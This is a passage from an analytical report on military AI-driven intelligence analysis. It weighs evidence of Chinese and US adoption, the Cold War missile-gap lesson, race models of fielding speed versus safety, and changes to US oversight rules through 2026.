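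Authors often complain about data. They have described poor sensors, incompatible standards and communications too slow to send large amounts of drone video. Newer articles in RAND's review describe a shortage of real data for air combat and underwater operations, and suggest collecting more during exercises and adding artificial data.

Trust is another problem. Some of the writers Bresnick cites fear that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or widen a war, and they criticise China's weak testing standards. PLA researchers in Haver's study found that current LLMs invent too much to be used directly on open-source intelligence. Others worry about "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only the explanations that the software offers. American analysts have much the same worries.

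The PLA may have particular difficulty with training. Its leaders have long complained that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent or make decisions on their own. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA hopes AI will compensate for this, although weak officers may overrule it at the wrong times. Bresnick thinks the PLA's centralised command may limit what it gains from decision software. Haver warns that models trained to follow Communist Party ideology could make intelligence less objective.

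Complaints like these are useful because the authors were writing for Chinese colleagues, not for foreign readers. They are also biased. An official of a sensor-industry alliance who called Chinese sensors inferior went on to ask for state support for the industry. Open criticism can damage a career in China, so Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. That is reasonable, but some of them may have been ordinary suggestions for improvement rather than admissions of failure.

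Findings also depend on which articles researchers sample. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or loss of control over AI in the PLA articles they read. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi studied about 370 articles from 2023 in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, and found both concerns.

### How US claims compare

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said that China has narrowed the technology gap with the United States. He may have classified evidence. But Chinese companies could close the gap in AI models while the PLA struggled to use them. The PLA could also make good use of models that lagged behind American ones. Probasco and colleagues point out that America's lead in the most advanced models doesn't guarantee that its military will adopt AI faster.

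In his April 2026 speech, Ellis also said the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, according to Government Executive. Doubling the reports will probably turn up more Chinese projects even if China's rate of progress stays the same. Ellis was arguing that his own agency should adopt AI faster, and a close race supports his argument.

The intelligence agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, a public report to Congress, treats China as the leading rival in AI. Like earlier editions, it leaves out the secret reporting behind its judgements, so outsiders cannot check them. A recent, narrower Pentagon report on China found, according to DefenseScoop, that in 2024 Beijing kept investing in AI for collecting and analysing intelligence and for helping commanders make decisions. This finding concerns the purchase stage, and the procurement records support it.

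A fair comparison applies the same four stages to both countries.

| Stage | Public evidence for China | Public evidence for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Research papers and company images | Exercises and demonstrations with the Maven Smart System (MSS) |
| Purchase | Thousands of notices, mostly for small projects | Large contracts with Palantir and AI companies |
| Fielding | Logistics systems; probable use of DeepSeek for unclear purposes | Over 100,000 MSS users, and use in the war with Iran |
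| Effective use | No public results | Old accuracy figures and officials' claims |

The United States appears well ahead of China in fielding AI-driven analysis. Part of that apparent lead may be due to American officials discussing the Maven Smart System (MSS) publicly, while Chinese officials don't discuss its equivalents. The public evidence is too weak to show which country uses these systems more effectively.

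### Russia, Ukraine, Britain and NATO

The war in Ukraine provides stronger evidence of what Russia and Ukraine have fielded. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia was using the V2U, a drone that can search for and choose targets with AI. It based this partly on components from captured drones, including an Nvidia computing module. The module shows that the drone can run such software, but not how often the software picks the right target. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons. Far less is public about whether Russian intelligence staff use LLMs to analyse reports.

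Ukraine has fielded Delta, a system that puts drone video, sensor data and soldiers' reports on a shared map. Its defence ministry extended Delta across the armed forces in 2025 and said a related AI tool, Avengers, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That count may include the same tank several times if several drones film it. The ministry has not published the share of detections that were wrong.

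Britain's public record consists mostly of plans and trials. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. The British Army tested a related system called ASGARD during an exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The army reported success, but it also wanted to expand the project.

NATO bought a version of MSS from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase took only six months and that staff would begin using the system within 30 days. The contract is firm evidence that NATO bought the system, but the 30-day plan is weaker evidence that staff went on to use it. Neither shows that member states' own armed forces use MSS.

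### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The United States once badly misjudged how fast a rival was fielding a new technology. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In October a rocket of the same family put the satellite Sputnik into orbit, and many Americans feared that Soviet missiles would soon outnumber their own.

A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. Analysts had little evidence besides missile tests, estimates of factory capacity and Soviet boasts. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and flights over it ended after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960.

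In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, after more satellite passes, a new estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The 1958 projection for that year had been 20 to 50 times as high. Later evidence suggested that the true number was about four.

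The analysts of 1958 may have been right that Soviet factories could build hundreds of missiles, but they were wrong to infer that Soviet leaders would do so. The R-7 was enormous, slow to fuel and dependent on a huge launch site, so those leaders waited for a better design.

Several groups gained from the error. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and its intelligence staff argued for higher Soviet numbers than the Army and Navy accepted. Convair built the American Atlas missile, and one of its vice-presidents, Thomas Lanphier, gave alarming figures to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained for a while because the error made his country look stronger than it was. Many of these people may have been sincere, but few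 had a reason to question the high numbers.

Belief in a missile gap helped to raise spending. President Eisenhower doubted the gap but still sped up missile programmes after Sputnik. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for money to accelerate the Polaris missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The satellite findings didn't reverse the build-up, and the United States eventually fielded 1,000 Minutemen. Fear of a gap was only one cause, and military planners also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack.

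### Why software is harder to count

Satellites could settle the Cold War argument about Soviet missiles because an R-7 needed a launch site visible from orbit. An AI model is harder to observe because it fits on a few disks, and an army can copy it to 500 headquarters overnight. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its computers analyse intelligence or recommend films.

A correct count of a rival's AI detectors would also be less useful than a correct count of Soviet ICBMs. Each additional ICBM increased what the Soviet Union could destroy, but 500 copies of a poor detector may do less for an army than one copy of a good one. The Soviet Union also needed years to build launch sites, whereas a software update could make an estimate of a rival's detector wrong within a day.

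Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals, so the missile gap does not show that rivals are usually behind. In July 1949 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came the following month.

### Checking a claim that a rival is ahead

These questions apply to both a minister's speech and a company's sales pitch. The right-hand column shows them applied to the claim that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence and is therefore ahead.

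| Question | Answer for the DeepSeek claim |
|---|---|
| Who makes the claim, and what could they gain? | TRS, which sells the software, says it supplied the PLA. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, thinks the use is likely. An American agency or supplier that repeats the claim may want a larger budget. |
| Where did it start? | In procurement records and TRS's own publications. Ten articles that repeat them add no new evidence. |
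| What task does the system do? | Open-source searches, questions and reports, according to TRS. That is no evidence about targeting or secret reporting. |
| Which stage does the evidence reach? | Purchase is likely and fielding is plausible, but nothing public shows effective use. |
| How old is the evidence? | Most of it dates from the first half of 2025, so the PLA may have made progress or dropped the project since then. |
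| Could the rival want to look stronger or weaker? | Publicity may help China deter an enemy or a company win orders. Secrecy may hide better systems. |
| Would the same evidence count at home? | An American contract for a chatbot wouldn't prove that US analysts had become more accurate. |
| Ahead of whom, and by what measure? | No public test compares Chinese and American analysts on the same material, with or without AI. |
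| What would change the answer? | Records from an exercise, an account from a user with nothing to sell, or error rates that an outsider could check. |

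## Deciding how fast to field: the case for being first

A leader who finds a rival close behind must still decide how much testing to give up to stay ahead. In January 2026, the Pentagon's leadership firmly favored speed.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon since 2025. In it he calls military AI a race, orders the department to become an "AI-first" force, and sets up seven projects, each under a single accountable leader (Department of War, 2026).

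| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | AI speeds up military simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Developers turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence shifts from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure", a phrase Hegseth does not explain |
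| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get leading AI models, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Officials work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

Hegseth told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to measure how fast the seven projects deploy their systems and to report the results monthly. The office must also rank other AI projects by speed and impact. New commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying its models. The CDAO's programmes continue under its new name, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

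Anything that slows fielding counts as a "blocker". A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, including those for testing, contracting and hiring. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth, in a speech on 12 January, described such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The head of the Air Force then told his own leaders, in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, to dismantle barriers.

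When the Pentagon released its previous strategy in November 2023, officials also wanted to move quickly, and spoke of adopting AI "responsibly and at speed" (Clark, 2023, *DOD releases AI adoption strategy*). Hegseth puts speed first, writing in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what its developers or users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word or estimate either risk.

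Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, object that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability (*The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*). That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", though he sets a number for speed, 30 days, and none for accuracy.

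The early results are mixed even on speed. Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of the effort, said in May that the number of AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). The seven projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by July, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon missed this deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status.

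The case for fielding first usually combines five claims:

1. AI analysis gives a large military advantage.
2. The advantage goes to whoever fields it first.
3. Rivals will not hold back.
4. Caution costs a significant amount of time.
5. Faulty systems do less harm than delay.

### How large the advantage is

Finding a launcher in five minutes may let an army hit it before it moves, which it probably couldn't do if the search took an hour. In the US exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell of 2,000, which also suggests a big saving in staff, even if AI accounts for only part of it.

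Abou-Elias and Hartung reply that the Pentagon has made such promises before. During the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland thought electronic sensors might change warfare as much as the tank or the helicopter had, but the Viet Cong found simple ways around them. After the 1991 Gulf War, government auditors examined the claim that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. They found that the air campaign had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target it destroyed.

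These cases are a reason to discount forecasts from officials and suppliers, though the cases don't show that sensors or guided bombs were useless. The figures for AI targeting also come from officials and suppliers, and they measure speed, not accuracy.

### Who gets the advantage

Fielding a system early can bring lasting gains, because real operations produce data for training the next version and staff learn where the software fails. Hegseth counts two decades of operational data among America's main strengths and argues that no other military can replicate it.

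But the first state to field a technology often loses its lead. Britain had the first flat-decked aircraft carrier in 1918, yet by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were making better use of carriers. Michael Horowitz studied cases like this in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a state's ability to benefit from a military innovation, which he calls adoption capacity, depends on whether it can pay for the innovation and reorganise its armed forces around it.

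LLMs are cheap compared with warships, so most states will be able to afford them. Reorganising an agency to use them is harder, because it may have to change how it trains analysts, whom it promotes and how it reviews their work. Buying a model early doesn't make those changes. If Horowitz is right, a state that reorganises well can overtake one that bought first.

Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, bring benefits slowly because thousands of organisations must adapt their work to them. Ding finds that the largest gains went to countries that spread such technologies widely, which takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. By the same reasoning, an agency with 5,000 analysts who can spot a bad summary may gain more than one with a slightly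 newer model and 50 specialists.

Kane and Chaudhry apply this thinking to the Pentagon. They welcome the removal of old barriers but warn that AI will stay confined to a few offices unless the department also invests in staff, policy and infrastructure. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, sees funding as another obstacle.

This weakens the case for the 30-day rule, because getting a model two months sooner adds little if few people know how to use it well. It is not a reason to start late, since reorganisation takes years and giving three million people access to GenAI.mil is one way to spread the technology.

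### Whether rivals will hold back

China's thousands of procurement requests are good evidence that it is pursuing the technology. Officials who want to field it quickly infer that American restraint would only give China the lead.

Chinese planners can make the same inference about the United States. A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to make itself safer makes others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Hegseth's memorandum refers to "the AI arms race", and a Chinese officer who wants a bigger budget could quote it, much as American officials quote Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that the Chinese writing puts pressure on US forces to adopt AI faster, and that hurrying can make institutions less willing to evaluate what they adopt. They work at the Pentagon's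 National Defense University and offer this as their opinion, not as a measured effect.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that spending on military AI did not amount to an "arms race", a term political scientists usually reserve for rivals whose military spending grows unusually fast. That may no longer be true, since the Pentagon now promises substantial sums for AI computing alone. He worried more that fear of falling behind would lead states to field unsafe systems, which could happen at any level of spending.

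Theory also gives some reason to expect restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a leading state and a lagging one that can each deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. The lagging state holds back from the risky technology until it catches up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. Highly hostile states may behave differently, and we can't tell from the model which description fits the United States and China.

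A rival that rushes may hurt itself. If the PLA fields a poor detector, its crews will waste missiles on decoys. Fear of a rival's haste is more justified when the rival's mistakes would also hurt others, as a false warning of attack would.

### How much time caution costs

The complaint about delay is well founded, because a model may be out of date before officials approve it for a classified network. But most of the approval time is spent on things other than testing whether the model works. If approval takes 18 months and a thorough test of the model's summaries takes two weeks, dropping the test would shorten the wait by less than 3%. An agency saves far more time by not repeating the security approval for every model. Hegseth's memorandum lets one office rely on another's approval, but it also lists testing as a blocker, alongside hiring rules.

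Skipping tests can also slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry point out that if nobody has identified where a model fails, its users learn not to trust it and then work around it. The model would count as deployed under Hegseth's speed measures, but analysts would be doing the work by hand.

### Speed and crisis stability

The least settled part of the argument is how the harm from delay compares with the harm from faults. Soldiers die when analysts fail to find the battery that is shelling them, but nobody is likely to open an inquiry into a tool that arrived too late. Faults, like the outdated records behind the strike on the school in Minab, are easier to trace.

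The largest possible harm is a war that neither side wanted. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by attacking first and both have time to check what they see. Fast analysis can make a crisis more stable by giving leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need 20 minutes to work out whether the warning is real, which leaves leaders 10 minutes to decide. If software cuts the analysis to 5 minutes, leaders have 25 minutes to decide.

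AI-driven analysis can also make a crisis more dangerous. A state that protects its mobile launchers by hiding them may fear that a rival can now find them all within minutes. In a crisis, it has a reason to fire before it loses them, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even sooner. The fear is enough to cause this even if the software doesn't work, so officials who exaggerate what their systems can do may add to the danger.

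More frequent checks also bring more false alarms. A warning system that makes 1,000 checks a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong will raise three or four false alarms a year. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the alarm as false. He needed time to think, and a commander can easily use the minutes that software saves to act sooner instead.

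Scharre compares the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices sharply down and most of the way back up in about half an hour. An exchange can halt trading during such a crash, but no higher authority can halt the fighting between two armies.

Annett and Giordano recommend that military planners include AI's effects on escalation in their wargames. Payne's simulated crises between LLMs are an early attempt.

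### A game with two states

A simple game shows how these claims fit together. Two states each choose to be careful or to rush. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | State B is careful | State B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by rushing, whether B is careful (4 against 3) or rushes (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

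The table leaves out the damage that a state's own faulty systems do to it. Subtract that expected cost from each of A's payoffs for rushing:

| A's choice | If B is careful | If B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Rush, with an expected cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Rush, with an expected cost of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the penalty for rushing is 0.5, A should still rush whatever B does. If the penalty is above 1, A should be careful even if B rushes. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment amounts to a claim that the penalty is below 1.

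Much of the dispute over speed is about the size of the expected loss from a serious failure, and even people who agree about China can disagree about that. Suppose everyone accepts that a serious failure would mean a loss of 5 points. An official who puts its probability at 10% calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and wants to rush, while a critic who puts it at 30% calculates 1.5 and wants to wait. The probability of failure also varies by task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and searching an agency's files is a different task, so the Pentagon would have to measure its own rate.

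Sometimes a failure also hurts the other state, as when a false warning starts a crisis. Suppose each state that rushes expects its failures to lower its own payoff by 0.8 and its rival's by 0.8. Rushing is still the better choice for each state, because waiting would not prevent the loss from its rival's failures. Both rush, and each ends up with 0.4 (2 − 0.8 − 0.8) instead of 3. A state that counts only the damage to itself will therefore rush too often.

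In the first version of the game, rushing is best whatever the rival does. The rival's choice matters when being the only one to rush brings little benefit. If the 4 in the first table is changed to 2.5, A prefers to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2.5) and to rush if B rushes (2 against 1). If *p* is the probability that B rushes, A expects 3 − 2*p* from caution and 2.5 − 0.5*p* from rushing, and the two are equal when *p* is one third. A state in this position should be careful unless it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to rush. An exaggerated report about the rival could then push both states into a race that neither wanted.

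### Racing to the precipice

Researchers have also modelled races in which each competitor can choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad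 as a disaster. A high *μ* means that capability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, all the teams choose the same level of safety and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Turning a loss into a win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
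- It would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1, so more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*) means less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

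| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than one that doesn't know. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader needs only enough of a lead to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9 and a 10% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 means a 90% risk.

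Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) develop this idea for states adopting a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance does more to raise the chance of victory. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to cut safety when they discover they are close.

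Accurate intelligence about a rival's progress is therefore valuable even to the leading state, because a long lead gives it time for testing. A false report that the rival has caught up would lead it to cut that testing short. People may react even more strongly than this reasoning implies, if the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) accurately summarises its result.

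### Why a single prize is a poor model of gradual adoption

These models fit a race for one decisive invention. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence in which the value of winning can vary from nothing to everything, and a government can either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. In AI-driven analysis, no single invention ends the competition. The Pentagon is still adding to Project Maven, which started in 2017, rivals can download similar AI models, and a state that comes second in one year still has a useful system.

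When agencies adopt software gradually, the benefit of a lead is roughly how much the software improves during the delay. Suppose a detector finds 90% of launchers, and a new version should find 91%. A careful agency tests the new version for three months while using the old one. An agency that rushes gains one percentage point for those three months if the new version is sound, but loses ten points if it has a hidden fault and finds only 80%. Rushing then improves detection on average only if fewer than one new version in 11 has such a fault.

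Suppose instead that staff would notice the fault within a week and go back to the old version. The ten-point loss would then last one week out of 13, an average of about 0.8 points over the three months. In that case, rushing is the better choice even if half of all new versions are faulty. The calculation covers only missed launchers, and a fault that led to strikes on civilians would have to count for much more.

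*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models something closer to gradual adoption. Competing firms earn profits throughout the race, and each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rivals' technology improves. The most advanced technology exposes everyone to a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm would stop if and only if the others did. If firms can't clearly see whether the others have stopped, each keeps racing and tries to outlast the rest. States differ from firms in many ways, but armed forces also compete continuously and can't easily see inside each other's systems.

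A few military cases do resemble a race for a single prize. A state that could suddenly locate all of its rival's missile submarines might gain a decisive advantage until the rival could counter it. But the rival would also have the most reason to panic in such cases, so they are a weak argument for haste.

### Setting the pace by use

Hegseth's 30-day deadline applies to new models in general, but the detector example suggests that an agency should set a separate pace for each use. It can base that pace on how much harm an error would do, how soon anyone would notice the error and whether staff could undo it.

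| Use | Harm from an error | Can staff notice and undo it? | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and translating, to decide what to read | An analyst overlooks a report | Usually, if someone samples the output | Field at once after security approval |
| Image alerts for warning | Wasted minutes, or a missed launcher | False alarms yes, misses often not | Field quickly, but keep the existing watch |
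| Drafting assessments | A minister acts on a wrong judgement | Sometimes, by issuing a correction | Start with one team and expand as results come in |
| Agents that change records | Wrong data spread to other offices | Only until others use the data | Wait for separate tests of each permission |
| Proposing targets | Deaths | No | Wait for full tests in the same terrain and conditions |
| Warning of nuclear attack | Possibly war | No | Slowest of all, with human analysts using separate sensors |

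For uses near the top of the table, the calculation is simple. Suppose a new translation model would save analysts 500 hours a week, a full test would take four weeks, and there is a 20% chance of a fault that would take 1,000 hours to correct. Waiting for the test would forgo 2,000 hours of savings if the model works, or an average of 1,600 if a faulty model saves nothing. Fielding the model at once would add an average of 200 hours of corrective work (20% of 1,000). The agency should field the model and test it while people use it.

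The same calculation doesn't work for uses such as targeting, because the harm from a wrongly chosen target can't be measured in analysts' hours. An agency can still make use of the testing period by running the new software alongside the existing process, with staff recording its recommendations but not acting on them. Developers then get real data and feedback within days, which is most of what Hegseth wants from rapid fielding, and a false detection harms nobody.

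In wartime, if enemy launchers fire every night, an extra month of testing means more deaths, and a commander may reasonably accept a detector with a shorter record than peacetime rules would require. Agencies can prepare by finishing the slow tests before a war and keeping the previous version installed, so that staff can switch back in minutes. They should also write down in advance the error rate at which staff must switch back, because a manager judged each month on speed has a reason to delay.

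## How competition has affected oversight

A manager under orders to field software quickly is poorly placed to decide when to stop, so people outside the programme need to be able to check it. The US government expanded its rules for such checks between 2020 and early 2025 and has since withdrawn or weakened some of them. Officials often cite rivals to explain these changes, but the evidence supports that explanation in only some cases.

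### Who can check these systems

| Who checks | What they need to see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | The working system, realistic data and records of past errors | Their budget and schedule may depend on the people they test |
| Military and agency lawyers | The evidence behind a target or search, and the time staff spent on it | They advise, and commanders decide |
| Inspectors general | Contracts, messages and logs from inside their own agency | A president can dismiss them |
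| Legislators | A list of uses, spending, waivers and serious incidents | Few of their staff have both the clearances and the technical training |
| Courts | Evidence in a case brought by someone the system harmed | Victims may never learn that software played a part, and governments can withhold secrets |
| Journalists | Documents, and insiders willing to talk | They cannot force anyone to answer |

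The US Army's augmented-reality headset shows what these checks can find. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop it, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a critical report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers could wear it comfortably in battle. The next year, a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the Army had spent about $1.5 billion.

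### The rules up to January 2025

In 2020, the Pentagon adopted ethical principles calling for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They are binding only if a directive or contract includes them. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, turned the principles into guidelines in 2021 and asked suppliers to fill in worksheets. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit's own review a year later found that suppliers left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

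A separate rule, Directive 3000.09, has covered autonomous weapons since 2012. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before fielding, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed this review. A 2023 revision relaxed the testing standard. Tests once had to "ensure" that a system would minimize failures, but now they need only "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

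President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, covered most other uses of AI in national security. It banned a few uses and required impact assessments and testing for others it classed as high-impact, such as labelling a person a terrorist. Agencies had to list these high-impact uses but did not have to show the list to Congress. They could waive the safeguards for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals, if compliance would seriously impede critical operations. Toh and Ayoub call these rules inadequate, but they think the memorandum did apply to software that identifies targets.

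The U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards* requires the director to set AI policies for intelligence agencies and review them every year. The policies must cover how agencies monitor and audit models, when they retrain or retire them, and what documents suppliers must provide. Congress required the first policies by 22 December 2024.

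The director, Avril Haines, signed ICD 505 about four weeks after that deadline and three days before Trump returned to office. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the directive is titled, each agency must:

- appoint a chief AI officer
- audit its AI periodically and test for unexpected changes in performance
- enter its models in a shared registry
- keep an inventory of restricted uses and of waivers, and report each waiver within three days
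- set up ways for staff to report misuse, anonymously where appropriate

Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to reject its findings. These records would be useful to an outside overseer, but the directive sends them to officials within the intelligence community, not to Congress.

ICD 505 applies only to intelligence agencies. NGA is one, but the CDAO, which took over oversight of the Maven Smart System (MSS) in 2026, is a Pentagon office outside the intelligence community. An intelligence unit that uses MSS for analysis should still have to follow the directive, but an ordinary combat headquarters that uses the same software probably does not.

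### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and had let the government become dependent on single suppliers. He also wrote, without giving evidence, that competitors were using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. However, the studies of PLA articles found that some Chinese military writers worry about losing control of AI.

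Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). As safeguards, Trump prohibited unlawful surveillance, made commanders and agency heads accountable, and told the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard testing methods. But he cancelled the old rules at once and gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write new ones for AI in national security systems. The testing methods were due a month later. It is unclear whether officials met either deadline.

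NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but does not name ICD 505. ICD 505 is based partly on other laws, so most of it probably remains in force. Its section on risk is more open to challenge because it adopts NSM-25's restrictions and minimum safeguards, which an agency could argue no longer apply.

The rules for targeting software may now have a gap. NSM-25 is no longer in force, and Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and attack targets, not programs that suggest targets to a person. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing rules for AI. The law of war applies to every strike, but it doesn't specify how often a detector may be wrong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole chain of software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system. Trump ordered an update of the directive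 by 3 September, which was a chance to close the gap.

| Rule | Legal force | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ethical principles, 2020 | Binding only where a directive or contract adopts them | Weak, with the 2021 guidelines for suppliers off the website |
| Directive 3000.09, revised 2023 | Binds the Pentagon, with waivers for urgent need | Update ordered by 3 September |
| NSM-25, 2024 | Bound agencies | Rescinded |
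| ICD 505, 2025 | Binds intelligence agencies | Not rescinded by name, but partly based on NSM-25 |
| Director's duty to set AI policy | Statute | In force, with additions from December 2025 |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Binds agencies | In force, but it depends on follow-up rules |

In March 2026, before NSPM-11, an unnamed official told Defense One that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was drafting a further set of rules for intelligence agencies, a policy framework and standards to speed AI adoption in cybersecurity and other technical tools (*ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*). The draft is not binding, and the director will still have to follow the statute when the final version appears.

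### What Congress has required

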